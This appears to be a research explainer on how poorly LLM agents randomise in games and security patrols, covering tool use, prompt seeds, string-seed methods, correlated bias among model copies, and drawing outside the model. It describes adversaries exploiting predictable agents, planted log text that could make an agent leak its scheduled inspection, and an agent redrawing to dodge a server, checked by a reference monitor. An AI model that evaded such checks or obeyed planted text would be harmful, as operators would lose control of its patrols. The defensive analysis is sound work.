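Suppose Row plays Top with probability q. Column then earns 10q + 20(1 − q) on average from Left and 20q + 10(1 − q) from Right. In equilibrium each player's mix has to make the *opponent* indifferent, so these must be equal, which gives q = 1/2. The $80 prize is Row's, so it affects Column's mix rather than Row's. Column must play Left with a probability p for which 80p + 10(1 − p) = 10p + 20(1 − p), which gives p = 1/8.

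When the largest prize was eight times the base amount, as it is here, models that reasoned before answering played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their decisions as Row. Human volunteers in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time. An opponent who expects this can always play Right, which leaves Row with about $10 instead of the $18.75 it would average in equilibrium.

In all 48 replies that Foster read from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

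Average frequencies can hide such behaviour. When the two matching prizes were equal, in all 1,440 replies Gemma as Row chose the action listed first, so anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice. But because Foster had listed the actions in both orders equally often, Gemma played Top exactly half the time, as equilibrium requires.

The second test removed the game and gave the models the probabilities directly. When these were unequal, the three commercial models chose the less likely letter in 6 of 2,880 decisions. If they had followed the instructions, they would have chosen it about 500 times.

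Showing the models their previous choices brought the frequencies closer to the stated probabilities but left the next choice predictable. With a stated probability of 50%, five of the six models chose each letter about equally often, but they switched letters between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time. An adversary who always bet on a switch would guess correctly at that rate, compared with 50% if the choices were random. Gemma produced exactly five of each letter in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, while a fair coin would do so in about 12.

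### What a random-number tool repairs

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it almost every time and applied a rule such as "choose J if the number is below 0.25". Their average errors, which had ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points, fell to between 0.9 and 3.0, roughly what chance alone would produce.

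In matching pennies, the models had to decide for themselves whether to use the tool and with what probabilities. To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to find the opponent's best fixed action and the other to calculate what that action would earn. The last two columns show this gain relative to the opponent's equilibrium earnings, averaged over both roles and all prizes. The other columns cover only Row's decisions with the largest prize.

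| Model | Used the tool | Top without tool | Top with tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
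| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Gemma almost never used the tool when a large prize was at stake. Nemotron usually used it, but with the wrong probabilities. As the Column player, Nemotron played Left 31% of the time, while equilibrium requires 12.5%, which helps explain why it remained the easiest to exploit.

The gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the data don't rule out that an opponent who knew the exact probabilities for every prompt would gain up to 14% against Haiku and 19% against Luna.

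*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) examines only the decision to randomise. Five models played a game in which each side has seven horses of different speeds and picks an unused one each round, without seeing the other's pick. Choosing at random among the remaining horses, with equal probability, is an equilibrium strategy. Before every round, the system gave each model a random pick that it could use or ignore. The weaker models mostly ignored the random picks, even when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium. The stronger models used them more often when given that hint, but stopped using them against a weaker, predictable opponent. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt, so the differences between individual models are uncertain.

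### Other sources of randomness

An operator can let the model write and run its own code instead of offering a dedicated tool. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models wrote correct calls to Python's random-number generator, but successive calls gave the same results. The environment that ran the code restarted each time, apparently with the same seed. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock helped, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out that step, and calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results. An adversary may also be able to guess a seed taken from the clock.

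Another option is to put a random number, or seed, in the prompt and have the model convert it into a choice. Gu and colleagues gave a model the seed 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this reliably when choosing evenly among ten digits. The method requires a fresh seed for every call, and anyone who reads the prompt can work out the action. If the model has to invent the seed itself, the bias returns, because models also produce some seeds more often than others.

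In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) propose a method that needs no outside source of randomness. They prompt the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string. Models often did this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For example, the codes of "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81. Their sum, 243, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so a patrol agent that numbers servers A to D from 0 to 3 would inspect server D.

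Adding many characters can cancel out the bias in each. Suppose there are two options and each character's code is even with probability 0.7. If the characters are independent, the sum of n codes is even with probability

1/2 + (1/2)(2 × 0.7 − 1)ⁿ,

which falls from 70% for one character to 50.5% for five. Misaki and Akiba also prove a version for characters that depend on earlier ones, using a randomly chosen hash function instead of a sum. It requires every character to remain somewhat uncertain even when the earlier ones are known.

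The method reduced the error in 24 of 25 combinations of five models and five sets of stated probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 came close to a real random-number generator. In rock-paper-scissors, a model using the method played 100-game matches against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The programs could see all previous moves, but the model could not. Its average score was near zero, the expected score for a perfectly random player. The model scored lower when simply told to play randomly, and it lost consistently when free to play as it liked.

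These opponents studied only the moves, but an attacker could also study the model. Misaki and Akiba report that models can write complex strings even at temperature zero, where the software draws nothing at random. Anyone with the same model, prompt and settings could then, in principle, reproduce the string and the action. The method also fails if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the calculation wrong.

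| Source of randomness | What the operator relies on the model to do |
|---|---|
| Random-number tool | Use the tool, choose the right probabilities and follow the result |
| Number or seed in the prompt | Convert it correctly and follow the result |
| Random string written by the model | Write an unpredictable string, convert it correctly and follow the result |

### Copies with the same bias

Agents that run on the same model with the same prompt and settings have the same token probabilities, so they share every bias. Observing one agent is therefore as informative about its copies as observing the copies themselves. An attacker who knows the model and can guess the prompt may be able to estimate the bias without observing any of the agents, by sending the prompt to the same model and counting the answers. But small changes to the prompt can alter the bias. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 chose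 an action 29 percentage points less often when the action was labelled J instead of F.

Adding copies therefore does little to protect the servers. Four agents that chose servers with Gemini 3.1 Pro's frequencies would all miss server D 99.6% of the time, compared with 32% for four agents that independently picked each server with equal probability.

Without the tool, two copies of a model playing Row with the largest prize made the same choice 90% to 99% of the time in Foster's experiments. They would agree 50% of the time if they played the equilibrium independently. With the tool, agreement fell to about 50% for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron but stayed at 98% for Gemma.

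Copies of a model still make similar choices when they have a reason to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Across 16 models, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference.

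Pairing different models and raising the temperature both reduced agreement, but people still did better. Developers train their models on similar text, so using several suppliers doesn't guarantee independent behaviour. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Some biases do differ between suppliers. When Jang and colleagues asked models from five other families for a number from 1 to 100, the most common answers for each family were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

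### Drawing outside the model

An operator can avoid these problems by making the draw in trusted code outside the model. For the patrol, a short program would store the four probabilities, draw a server using the operating system's cryptographic random number generator, and pass the choice to the agent. Every copy of the agent would get its own draw. The program should reveal each result only when the inspection is due, so that text planted in a log can't get the agent to disclose it early.

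The operator should also set the probabilities whenever it can calculate them, since several models in Foster's game chose badly even with the tool. When the probabilities depend on a judgement that only the model can make, the model can give them as numbers and leave the draw to the program. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o reproduce the results of opinion surveys in two ways. When it estimated the distribution of answers directly, 22% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey, compared with 46% when it answered one at a time as 100 imaginary respondents.

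This works less well when nobody can list the possible actions in advance, such as when an agent has to word a message unpredictably. The model can draft several versions for the program to choose from, but its biases still affect which versions it drafts.

The agent must then carry out the action as drawn. If it can redraw once after getting server D, the chance of inspecting D falls from 1/4 to 1/16, and an attack there succeeds 94% of the time. With up to four draws, the number Foster allowed, the attack succeeds 99.6% of the time. The program should therefore make one draw per inspection and record it. A reference monitor can refuse an inspection of any server other than the one drawn, and the operator can treat a missing inspection as a breach.
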